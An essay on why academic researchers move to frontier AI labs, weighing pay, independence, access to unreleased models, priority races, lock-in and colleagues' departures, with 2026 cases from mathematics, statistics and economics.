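It is hard to measure how much salary researchers will give up for better conditions, because the most able ones tend to get both good conditions and good pay. A simple comparison of jobs can therefore make it look as if researchers give up no salary for freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got around this by asking biologists, most of them finishing postdoctoral positions, about all the job offers they had. The main sample had 66 people with 166 offers. Stern compared each person's offers with one another, which removed the effect of differences in ability between people.

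Among job offers made to the same biologist, those that allowed publishing paid about 25% less than those that didn't. The difference vanished when Stern ignored who had received which offer, as we would expect if better scientists get offers with both more freedom and higher pay.

This is good evidence that some scientists value independence highly, but the estimate is rough. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on the few that did not. When Stern dropped the academic jobs, the wage discount shrank and was only marginally significant. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, describes lasting credibility problems with estimates of this kind.

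Stern's results give less support to the idea that people will accept lower pay for access. The closest thing to an internal model in his survey was cutting-edge equipment, and job offers with better equipment paid more, although that result did not hold when the academic jobs were excluded. A likely explanation is that good tools also make a scientist more valuable to the employer, who then offers higher pay. Frontier labs may likewise offer both the best pay and the best models, which would attract outside researchers more strongly than if they had to choose between the two.

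Researchers also vary widely in how much they value publishing. *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that some would give up publishing without any compensation. Those who valued publication mainly as a way to get jobs wanted less compensation than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. If AI researchers are similar, a small improvement in the labs' offer will first attract people who publish mainly to advance their careers. The researchers who remain outside will increasingly be those most committed to open research, who are also the most expensive to recruit.

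### How much access could be worth

Suppose a researcher values each unit of uplift at \$100,000 a year. In the AI Futures projections, staff at a lab have an uplift of 2.8 in June 2028, and outsiders with three-month-old models have 2. The difference is 0.8, so access is worth \$80,000 a year. By February 2029 the uplifts are 84 and 9, and access is worth \$7.5 million a year.

Now suppose the researcher instead values uplift at \$100,000 times its natural logarithm. Each doubling of output is then worth the same amount, about \$69,000, however productive the researcher already is. The value of access becomes

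\$100,000 × ln(uplift inside ÷ uplift outside)

| Projected date | Uplift inside and outside | Value of access, \$100,000 per unit | Value of access, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 and 2 | \$80,000 | \$34,000 |
| February 2029 | 84 and 9 | \$7.5 million | \$223,000 |

Both columns use the same projections. The value of access grows about 94-fold in eight months if each unit of output has a fixed value, but less than sevenfold if value rises with the logarithm of output. The larger figure comes almost entirely from assuming that the eightieth unit is worth as much to the researcher as the first.

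That assumption might be nearly right for someone trying to solve a safety problem before a deadline, if every extra result improves the odds of success. It seems wrong for someone who mainly wants a good career and interesting work, since nobody can check, explain or get credit for 84 times as many results. So a forecast of large uplift doesn't by itself show that access will outweigh everything else.

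Suppose a researcher values independence at \$400,000 a year and would earn \$100,000 more at a lab. In June 2028, the researcher stays outside under either assumption. In February 2029, the lab's offer is worth \$7.6 million under the fixed-price assumption, so refusing looks absurd, but it is worth \$323,000 under the logarithmic one, so the researcher still stays outside.

The outsider in February 2029 also has an uplift of 9, more than three times what lab staff had the previous June. Someone who only wanted to get a certain amount of work done could be delighted with that. Much of the pull toward the labs comes from competing with people who have an uplift of 84.

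### The race to be first

Scientists get much of their credit for being first. Suppose an insider and an outsider start on the same problem, and each has a constant chance of solving it in any given week. If the insider's chance is k times the outsider's, then whenever one of them solves it, the odds are k to 1 that it was the insider. So

probability that the outsider is first = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

With equal tools, k is 1 and the outsider wins half the time. If the insider works three times as fast, k is 3 and the outsider wins 25% of the time. The projected uplifts for June 2028 give a k of 1.4 and a 42% chance for the outsider, while those for February 2029 give a k of about 9.3 and a chance of about 10%. The outsider's chance also falls as the number of insiders grows. Against ten insiders working separately, each three times as fast as the outsider, it is 1 in 31.

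The formula assumes that discovery is partly luck. If a problem took a fixed amount of work, the faster researcher would win every time from an equal start. An outsider who notices a good question before the labs do can also start earlier, and may then win without their model. If a problem takes an outsider a year on average and k is 3, a six-month head start raises the outsider's chance of winning from 25% to about 55%.

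Losing the race would matter most if the winner took all the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested whether that happens in structural biology, where teams work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require teams to upload each structure to a shared database, which hides it until around the time of publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had independently finished the same structure before either knew about the other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

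The losing paper received 21% fewer citations, which left it with 44% of the pair's total. If AI research divided credit the same way, an outsider facing a k of 3 would expect

25% × 56 + 75% × 44 = 47% of the citations

In an even race, each side gets 50%. When the insider is three times as fast, the outsider's share falls by only three percentage points if credit is shared, compared with 25 if the winner takes everything.

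Competing with a frontier lab would probably lead to a larger loss, partly because both teams in the main sample had finished their projects, while a lab with a much better model might publish when an outsider was halfway through or hadn't begun. Hill and Stein also studied teams that lost at an earlier stage, and found that they took 1.4 years longer to deposit their work than teams that lost after depositing. Many used the time to broaden the project or build on the winner's findings, which recovered part of the loss.

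Reputation also affects how citations are split. When a well-known team beat an obscure one, it got 65% of the citations, but when the obscure team won, it got only 46%. An unknown outsider racing a famous lab that is three times as likely to win (k = 3) would then expect about 38%. Novices' future work also received 34% fewer citations after they lost a race, compared with 16% fewer for veterans.

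Fear of losing a race to publish may influence researchers' job choices more than actual losses do. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein guessed that the losing paper would get 59% fewer citations, nearly three times the real penalty. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%. A graduate student who hears that AI labs are far ahead could easily overestimate the penalty in the same way and join one to avoid it.

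A second experiment has some value as confirmation, which Hill and Stein suggest may protect losing teams better in experimental work than in pure mathematics. A second proof of a settled theorem may attract little attention unless it explains something the first did not.

### When colleagues leave

A university job is less attractive after good colleagues have gone, so one researcher's departure can lead the next to leave too.

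In a hypothetical group of five researchers, a lab's offer is worth \$300,000 a year to each, counting pay and access. They differ in how much they value staying, and each departure makes staying worth \$50,000 less to those who remain.

| Researcher | Value of staying with all five present | Value of staying after the earlier departures |
|---|---|---|
| A | \$280,000 | \$280,000 |
| B | \$320,000 | \$270,000 |
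| C | \$360,000 | \$260,000 |
| D | \$400,000 | \$250,000 |
| E | \$440,000 | \$240,000 |

At first only A prefers the lab. Once A moves, B prefers it too, and then so do C, D and E. Each makes the better choice available at the time. Before anyone moved, their five jobs were worth a total of \$1.8 million a year to them, and the five lab positions are worth \$1.5 million. A gained \$20,000 a year, and the other four lost \$320,000 between them. The lab's offer is a perverse incentive in the sense used here because A has no reason to count the others' losses.

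The chain of departures depends on how much each one costs the remaining researchers. If each cost them \$15,000 instead of \$50,000, B would stay and nobody else would leave.

The best evidence on this comes from the Nazi government's dismissal of professors from German universities, which began in 1933. Some departments lost excellent scientists for reasons unrelated to the departments' performance. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality matters*, found that these losses seriously harmed doctoral students in mathematics. A rise of one standard deviation in faculty quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal.

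Professors who kept their posts seem to have been much less affected. *Peer Effects in Science* covers physics, chemistry and mathematics at German universities from 1925 to 1938, and finds no evidence that local colleagues made professors more productive. An earlier version of the paper reports that professors did depend strongly on good co-authors, whether or not they worked at the same university. When an AI professor joins a lab, the greatest research loss may therefore fall on students in the department and co-authors at other universities, with little effect on the professor's departmental colleagues.

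Recent evidence from AI also shows harm to students. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* examines AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money. According to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, doctoral students were affected most, and the effect was strongest when the professors had left before the students enrolled. That timing suggests the harm came from lost teaching, and not just from the disruption of a supervisor's sudden exit.

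The feedback is therefore probably slower than in the five-person example. A department that loses good teachers trains weaker researchers, who become less useful collaborators and teachers a few years later. Firms also recruit students directly. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference increased moves to top technology firms most among students and postdocs, many of whom had not yet taught anyone.

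People outside the university also lose research when computer scientists leave for companies. Miserocchi and colleagues compared computer scientists who moved to six large technology companies with others who took tenure-track jobs. Five years after the move, those at the companies were publishing about 57% less than the comparison would predict. The researchers estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and nearly 2,000 other computer science papers each year as a result. They are cautious about the total because people may publish unusually fast while trying to get hired, which would make the later drop look too large. The study also doesn't cover moves to Anthropic or OpenAI.

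### Why leaving is harder than joining

A researcher might join a lab for two years, planning to return to their previous work afterward. The economist Gary Becker's distinction between general and firm-specific skills helps explain why that plan often fails. General skills, such as programming, are useful to many employers. Firm-specific skills, such as knowing one company's internal software, raise a worker's output only at that company. A worker with many firm-specific skills is worth more to their current employer than to any other, so they would usually take a pay cut if they left.

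An internal model has a similar effect even if the researcher learns nothing. Someone who produces nine times as much with the lab's model as with the public one loses that advantage when they leave. If they have spent two years directing the lab's agents and tools, their skills also may not transfer to older public ones.

Leaving a firm can become harder after a researcher joins, even if joining may have been a close decision, because the access they would give up can grow in value. In the worked example, a researcher who joins in June 2028 gets access worth between \$34,000 and \$80,000 a year. Leaving the following February means giving up access worth between \$223,000 and \$7.5 million.

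Secrecy makes a return to university harder still. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who left universities for industry with researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 64% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group and obtained more than six times as many patents. A hiring committee that counts papers would see a weak record. About 70% of those who went to industry were still there five years later.

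That figure doesn't prove lock-in, because people who like their jobs also stay. Their earnings rose 63% relative to those who changed universities, which is reason enough for many to stay. The data also end in 2021, before internal models could do much research. But professors now describe something close to lock-in. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 cites The Information's report that Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who joined labs on sabbatical to stay there. He thinks it would be very hard for them to give up industry's resources to work with poorly equipped graduate students.

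Lock-in also gives a lab power over its researchers. If the lab knows they would be far less productive after leaving, it can offer smaller raises or ask them to accept stricter rules on publishing. Whether it can do this without losing them depends on who else is hiring.

### Rival labs, public release and automation

Several frontier labs bid against one another for researchers. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic loses access to one internal model and gains access to another of roughly similar ability. Exclusive access therefore ties researchers to the small group of frontier labs much more than to any one of them, and no lab can easily use it to hold down pay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes researchers moving repeatedly between leading labs despite enormous pay packages. This competition protects researchers already at these labs but doesn't help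 universities, which have to compete with the labs' higher pay as well as their better models.

Top researchers also told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some may have more practical independence at a lab than at a university where they spend months applying for grants. For them, the right-hand side of the joining condition could be close to zero, in which case they would join even if the public had the same model.

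A lab can restore much of the outside option almost overnight by releasing its model for anyone to buy. This is an important difference from Becker's skills, because an engineer who knows one company's software can't make other companies adopt it. A shorter release lag also helps, though how much again depends on what researchers value. In the February 2029 projection, outsiders with six-month-old models have an uplift of 3.3 instead of 9. On the logarithmic assumption, cutting the lag from six months to three reduces the value of access from about \$324,000 to \$223,000. At a fixed price per unit, it falls only from about \$8.1 million to \$7.5 million, so people who value output that way would still want to be inside. Release also doesn't change the differences in computing budgets.

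Concentrating researchers in one lab may have benefits. Axios notes that research programs depend on trust and on teams that stay together for a long time, and a large team with a good model might achieve things that the same people could not if they were spread across ten universities. If so, the five researchers' move could benefit society even though it left them worse off on average. The German evidence gives little support to the idea that good scientists improve each other just by sharing a building, but it comes from interwar physicists and may not apply to a team training one very large model together. The benefit to society depends largely on whether the lab shares what the team discovers, and the shift from papers to patents is a discouraging sign.

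Automation is the strongest reason to doubt the largest numbers. By the time insiders have an uplift of 84, the model is doing most of the work, and a lab may prefer to spend scarce computing power on more copies of it than on a new employee's experiments. Access could then be worth millions to a researcher whom no lab wants to hire. The joining condition covers only whether the researcher would want to join, and leaves out whether a lab would make an offer.

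Expecting automation can still make researchers more eager to join a lab now. Some told Axios that they see less and less time left in which their expertise earns a premium. A job at a lab may also be the only way to have access later, if the lab keeps its existing staff when it stops recruiting. Someone who expects hiring to end before 2029 would have to join while access was worth \$34,000 a year to have it when it was worth \$223,000.

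## Who has moved to the labs, and how much access explains

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (Maslej and colleagues, 2024) gives 70.7% for 2022. Nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT, so exclusive access to the labs' best models can't explain it.

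That share is also a poor guide to the moves of 2026, because it includes jobs at banks as well as jobs at OpenAI and leaves out anyone who was already a professor. Several of the best-known recruits of 2026 were tenured professors in mathematics, statistics and economics at the height of their careers. We can't estimate how many people are moving to the labs from a few famous cases, but some of these recruits have given their reasons.

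### Mathematics and statistics

On July 23, 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who had just won the Fields Medal, announced that he would soon join OpenAI. His stated reason was safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reports that he told the *Toronto Star* that AI safety is the most important question of our time and that the best place for him to work on it is inside a machine learning lab. A year earlier, he had co-written a paper on the ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he wants to use mathematicians' formal language and verification methods to evaluate AI and understand its decisions.

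He also doubts that his old job will last. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, quotes him saying that he does not expect the mathematics profession to survive in its present form. He had earlier written that his whole main research area would disappear once someone solved the general form of one conjecture, Zilber–Pink. The prospect of an AI solving it worsens a mathematician's outside option whether that AI is public or private, so releasing every internal model would not restore that option and might make it worse.

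Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, announced on May 30 that he was joining OpenAI to work on model training. He explained why in an interview with 胡 (2026), *独家专访丨苏炜杰加入OpenAI*. His university group had proposed many ideas about AI algorithms but, unlike a frontier lab, lacked the computing power and infrastructure to test them at scale. Basic questions he had long cared about were also now coming up in the largest models.

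OpenAI had approached Su first, when Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, called him in December 2025 to ask if he was interested. Su thinks labs now have mature infrastructure and coding agents but lack people who can propose good hypotheses and design good experiments. If he is right, more statisticians may be moving because labs are making them more offers, even if they find labs no more attractive than before.

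### Economics

*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that between May and July, Google and Anthropic hired three professors who study AI's effect on jobs. Google hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia.

Imas announced the move on May 8. Blockchain News' *Google DeepMind hires AGI economics director* summarizes his plan to study AI agents in markets and the effects of very advanced AI on work, wealth and institutions. The summary covers the job more than his reason for doing it at Google instead of in Chicago. According to Tiku, such offers generally include better pay, perhaps stock options, large computing resources, sought-after data, and a problem that the companies bill as the world's most urgent. Any of these could have persuaded Jones or Korinek.

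A lab's records of how people use its models may be the most useful thing it can offer an economist, more useful than the models themselves. But Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May, told Tiku that the usage data companies share are less useful for predicting job losses than outsiders may assume, because a worker's conversations with ChatGPT give only partial information. To the extent that data attract economists to the labs, a lab could reduce that attraction by sharing more data, without releasing any models.

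### Pay

The best-documented offers predate the current gap between internal and public models. In late 2023, The Information's *OpenAI's New Weapon in Talent War With Google* reported pay packages of \$10 million for researchers. OpenAI's recruiters told Google staff that if they joined quickly, they would get stock at a company valuation of \$27 billion, shortly before a share sale at more than \$80 billion, which would nearly triple the stock's value on paper.

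An offer of \$10 million over four years is \$2.5 million a year. In the worked example for June 2028, access to an internal model was worth at most \$80,000 a year, about a thirtieth as much. Few people get offers that large, and access would count for more in a junior researcher's decision. But pay alone could explain why the most sought-after people move to the labs.

Researchers seldom say publicly that they moved for money, so interviews probably understate how much it mattered. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. Axios also reported that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. Anthropic has since listed, so if applications now fall while its internal lead stays the same, that would suggest money had been a major reason people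 applied.

### Computing power

The recruiters who tried to hire Google's staff in 2023 also claimed that researchers would have more computing power at OpenAI. Google had advanced internal models of its own, so the promise shows that a lab can use computing power to attract people who already have good models. Su's account also suggests that computing power matters, because he couldn't have run his large experiments in Philadelphia even if OpenAI had let him use its best model there.

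Computing power and access are hard to separate, though, because each makes the other more valuable. Suppose a researcher produces ten good results a year at a university, and the lab's model and chips would change that number as follows:

| | University's computing power | Lab's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 10 | 20 |
| Internal model | 15 | 40 |

In a hypothetical case, moving to a lab lets a researcher produce 30 more results. The lab's internal model would add five results if the researcher still used the university's chips, but 20 if the researcher already had the lab's chips. Access to the model therefore explains a sixth of the gain if it is counted before the chips and two-thirds if it is counted after them, and both answers are valid. If the researcher gave one main reason for the gain in a survey, that answer would miss the 15 results that require both the model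 and the lab's chips.

The problem gets worse as AI agents do more of the research. A lab's chips then run both its experiments and the agents that design them, so part of a large computing budget goes to using the internal model.

### Access to internal models

Neither Tsimerman nor Su named unreleased models as a reason for moving. Top researchers who described the labs' attractions to Axios in August 2026 did not include unreleased models either.

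They do appear in more general discussions of the choice. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, the two academics who turned the labs down, point out that lab researchers use models months ahead of the best public ones. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, a guide for people considering such jobs, lists access to frontier models, computing power and infrastructure among the reasons to join.

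People who moved to the labs rarely mention access to models, but I would not read much into that. They can't easily judge an unreleased model until they have the job, and afterward they may not be free to discuss it. Su declined to describe his work at OpenAI. Still, if access were already the main attraction, it would be a little surprising that they mention it so rarely.

Mathematicians have had the clearest view of what they are missing without access to the labs' internal models. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing question about arranging dots on a plane. Tsimerman said at the time that he would have accepted the answer into any journal "without hesitation", according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*. The same article reports that an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude to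 attempt the Riemann hypothesis and got a new finding on a related problem. A young number theorist could reasonably conclude that the most interesting work now happens inside two or three companies.

Public models produce striking results too. In July a start-up founder, Dmitry Rybin, kept prompting ChatGPT until it refuted a hypothesis about network flows. According to 量子位, a former student of Tsimerman's who works at Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 the same month to disprove the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture overnight. Although the mathematician was an insider, Fable 5 was on sale to the public.

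The physicist Xi Yin described how much AI sped up his work before he joined OpenAI. In April, while still at Harvard, he estimated that AI had made the coding in his research at least 100 times faster, though it needed a lot of human supervision. 量子位's *中科大少年班天才离职OpenAI，哈佛史上最年轻华人正教授，只待了5个月* (2026) reports him saying that code AI wrote in a few weeks would have taken him ten years. Self-reported speed-ups tend to be too high, and coding is only part of physics. Still, he got most of that gain without being an OpenAI employee. If OpenAI's internal model then doubled his speed, he would gain far less from that than from the first speed-up, unless he valued every extra unit of output equally.

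### Influence and safety

Some people join a lab because they want to affect what it builds. Jasjeet Sekhon, a former Harvard and Yale professor who became Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said he believed it was the lab "best positioned to develop AGI safely to empower humans", as quoted in CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The performance engineer Brendan Gregg writes in *Why I joined OpenAI* (2026) that the environmental impact and financial cost of AI data centers were growing so fast that he wanted to work on the problem directly. Setting a lab's strategy or tuning ChatGPT's servers requires working at the lab, however good the public models are.

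Tsimerman's concern about safety is harder to classify. He didn't cite access as a reason for his move, so the move is not by itself evidence that access attracts researchers. But he thinks a lab is the best place for safety work, and access could be part of why. According to the guide for safety researchers, some projects benefit massively from elevated access to frontier models. These include testing whether a model is dangerous, building model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it), and working out how people could oversee AI more capable than themselves.

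We could separate the two motives by asking whether Tsimerman would have stayed in Toronto if OpenAI had let him use the same models there. That access might have kept him at the university if he mainly needed the models for his research, but it would have made no difference if he wanted to influence when OpenAI trains or releases a system.

Concern about safety also leads people to leave labs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September 2026 over self-improving models, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026). Coxon gave up access to the models that seemed worrying. A month later, Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged others to leave too in *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*. Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wrote that he had once believed what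 he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. This is a reason to be cautious about everyone's stated motives, even sincere ones, because a researcher who wants the lab's chips, salary and models may be more easily persuaded by the safety case for joining.

### Staying outside

Chandar and Frazier take the labs' advantages seriously but draw the opposite conclusion from Tsimerman's. They argue that knowledge of the most advanced AI is collecting in what they call the "Silicon Tower", and that it brings productivity, profit and power to those who have it. Friends and colleagues have left Stanford and the University of Texas, where the two work, to join the labs. As professors and students leave, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

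Their argument implies that each researcher who leaves for a lab causes a loss that falls on others. It also implies that independence becomes more valuable as the labs get further ahead, because informed outsiders become scarcer. So a wider access gap could push some researchers away from the labs, or at least strengthen their reasons for staying out. But that won't keep many people at universities if the public gets most of the benefit and the researcher bears most of the burden. The two authors could also make this choice more easily than a technical researcher, since people can study labor markets and law without an unreleased model.

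Insiders also learn things before outsiders do. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a Redwood Research post, Buck and Anders estimate how useful an employee's private information is for making AI go well. They ask how far into the future Buck would have to see with a crystal ball to find it equally useful. Their median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the lab employees they asked.

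"Perverse Incentives When AI Labs Keep Their Best Models to Themselves" suggests that the most valuable secrets concern safety work, such as how labs train a model's character, what goes wrong and how staff respond, followed by early knowledge of new models. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. But employees learn mostly about their own company, and not everything about it. The paper's rough guess is that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-informed outsider and the chief executive.

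The estimate is for someone with unusually good contacts who hears industry gossip and often talks to lab staff. A doctoral student at a university far from San Francisco would presumably learn much more by joining a lab, so the prospect of better information may most attract the people who now have the least. Buck and Anders also leave out the benefit of using the newest models for research. They wrote after Anthropic had published test results for Mythos but before it released any model of that class, so outsiders could read how good the model was but couldn't use it.

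Buck thinks outsiders currently know enough to make reasonable decisions. That may change if one company pulls ahead, since it would face less pressure to release its models and could become more secretive. Two and a half months of private information would also matter more if AI were improving faster.

### Moves that don't fit a one-way flow

Yin left OpenAI in early November, about five months after joining, and said he wanted to explore new directions. Harvard's physics department still listed him as a professor. Lock-in should make leaving harder, and one case can't refute that, but whatever he gained from OpenAI's models wasn't enough to keep him.

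Many of the academics who joined labs in 2026 have kept their university posts. Tsimerman, Su, Imas, Jones and Korinek are all on leave, as is OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji of Duke. Leave makes it less risky to try a lab, because the researcher gives up some independence for a year or two and has a job to return to. A fairly small attraction might then be enough, so these moves are weaker evidence of a strong attraction than resignations would be. However, most of the academics whom Akcigit and colleagues tracked after a move to industry were still there five years later. The number of academics now on leave who return to their universities when it ends will be a better measure.

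Other researchers move from one lab to another. Axios reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within about a month, and that several people Meta had recruited at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI. Access could explain part of a move from a weaker lab to a stronger one, but the researcher usually also gets more valuable stock and more interesting colleagues.

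People also leave labs to start companies, which means losing access to an internal model and, usually, many chips. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, co-founded the AI company Discovery Loop. Lilian Weng left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, but returned to OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team working on recursive self-improvement. By then, four of Thinking Machines' six co-founders had left, three of them for OpenAI, according to 新智元's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026).

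The start-up's troubles fit the access explanation but do little to confirm it. A well-funded company without a frontier model lost three founders to a company with one, which looks like an effect of exclusive access. But all three were returning to a former employer, and Weng had said that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused role.

### How to isolate access

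A good test needs a sudden change in what outsiders can use while pay and computing power stay the same. The US government created something close to this on June 12, 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days. If staff kept using the models during that time, the gap in access between them and outsiders widened suddenly, for reasons unrelated to recruitment.

A researcher could compare applications to Anthropic before and after that date, then subtract the change at a lab that kept its models on sale:

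effect of lost access = change at Anthropic − change at the comparison lab

Suppose weekly applications to Anthropic rose from 200 to 260, or 30%, while those to Google DeepMind rose from 150 to 165, or 10%. The estimated effect would be the difference, 20 percentage points. OpenAI would be a worse comparison because the government also limited its release of GPT-5.6.

Nineteen days is very little time to make a career decision, and many people probably expected the models to return. The withdrawal was also big news, which might have attracted applicants or frightened them off. Anthropic's November 30 pause on general release may be more useful evidence because it has no fixed end. But Anthropic also announced a delay to training its next model at the same time, and that delay could appeal to people who care about safety.

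Comparing fields would help separate the effect of access from that of admiration for Anthropic's caution. Exclusive access should attract mathematicians and programmers, whose work a better model speeds up a lot, more than lawyers or policy analysts. Admiration should affect both groups. If applications from mathematicians rose much more than those from lawyers, access would be the likelier explanation. The limits Anthropic put on Fable in June allow a similar comparison, since they affected outside researchers working on pretraining far more than those studying, say, how people use chatbots.

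Departures are also worth studying. If access to unreleased models keeps people at a lab, fewer should resign when those models are far ahead of the public ones than just after a public release has closed most of the gap. METR has dated when most Anthropic employees could first use each internal version, and those dates could be compared with resignations. Few researchers leave in any one month, so the comparison would probably need data from several years or several labs.

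A survey could start sooner. It would show researchers pairs of imaginary job offers that randomly vary the salary, computing budget, model access and freedom to publish, and ask which they prefer. If people were as likely to accept \$250,000 with the internal model as \$300,000 without it, access would be worth about \$50,000 a year to them. Varying the computing budget and the model separately would also show how much each adds to the other's value, which real job offers almost never reveal. People don't always choose as they say they would, so the results would need checking against records of actual applications, which the labs hold.

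The two large studies of researchers' moves, by Akcigit and colleagues and by Miserocchi and colleagues, can't settle how much access to internal models draws researchers to the labs, because neither follows people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic after those models became useful for research.

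## What researchers outside the labs lose

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are good places to look for outsiders' losses, because results there have dates and other people can check them. We also know something about the model behind each of three results from the second half of 2026. All three came from Anthropic, so other labs may differ.

| | Jacobian conjecture, July | 3SUM and shortest paths, October | Riemann hypothesis, November |
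|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5 | An internal Anthropic model | Claude, version unstated |
| Could outsiders use it? | Yes | No | Unclear, probably not |
| Outsiders' part | Checked and explained the answer | Earlier ideas, a simpler and stronger proof | The library it builds on, the checking programs, the checks |

### Who had which model

A polynomial map turns some numbers into others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture held that if such a map is reversible close to every point, it is reversible everywhere. On July 19, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) links to the formula. Anyone can check by hand that the map sends both (0, 0,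 −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), which means it can't be reversed.

Fable 5 went on public sale on June 9, according to The Monexus (2026). Excluding the time when the government had withdrawn the model, customers had had access to it for about three weeks by the day of the discovery. Outsiders therefore had a model good enough to find the counterexample, and one of them could have found it first. Alpöge may still have had an advantage in computing power or in Anthropic's own tools, which Hammersley emphasizes.

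Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Their computer-checked verification is dated July 20, and the mathematician Terence Tao posted an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the next day.

October's result was different. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could solve either of two problems much faster than the standard one. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic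 APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the result matters for theory but hardly at all for software.

The two academics state on their first page that an internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. They cut machinery the model had needlessly invented, added missing citations, replaced a randomized algorithm with a deterministic one, and extended the proof to a possibly harder problem.

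Virginia Vassilevska Williams then tested whether the internal model had been necessary. She had favored the same approach since 2019, and her student Shyan Akmal had written up their unsuccessful attempts in 2023. She gave those unpublished notes to two public models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, along with a paper stating related conjectures and a 1982 paper with the formula the approach had lacked. Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in about 20 minutes and found the remaining algorithm in another 31. Opus 5.5 took somewhat longer. Without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts.

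The test overstates what the public models can do, because by then she knew which old paper to attach. But at 20 minutes an attempt, someone with the notes could have tried fifty candidate papers in about 17 hours. The internal model's advantage seems to have been roughly what the notes supplied, a good idea about how to approach the problem.

The evidence on access is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November 20 announcement, in which Alpöge credits Claude without giving a version. Alpöge dates the advances between October 6 and November 16, and Fable 5.2 went on sale only on November 9. Alpöge could have used the older public model, but an Anthropic employee had already tried the problem with an internal version, and using anything but the best model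 available would be odd.

Outsiders checked the proof, which Alpöge released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. It builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that already contained an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within about a day dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted it. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes creating one of those programs, a proof checker with its own proof of correctness, after starting early parental leave in July.

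### Losing priority

Howlett writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months before July, any one of that summer's big AI results would have been enough to get a young mathematician a tenure-track job. As insiders get faster, outsiders are less likely to reach a result first. But only the October result clearly came from a model that outsiders couldn't buy, and even there, the people closest to the answer had not been using AI for research. Vassilevska Williams thinks she and Akmal were about an hour of Claude's time away from the answer. Outsiders lost priority partly because they lacked access to the labs' models and partly because they were unfamiliar with tools already on sale. Releasing models sooner would not fix that unfamiliarity.

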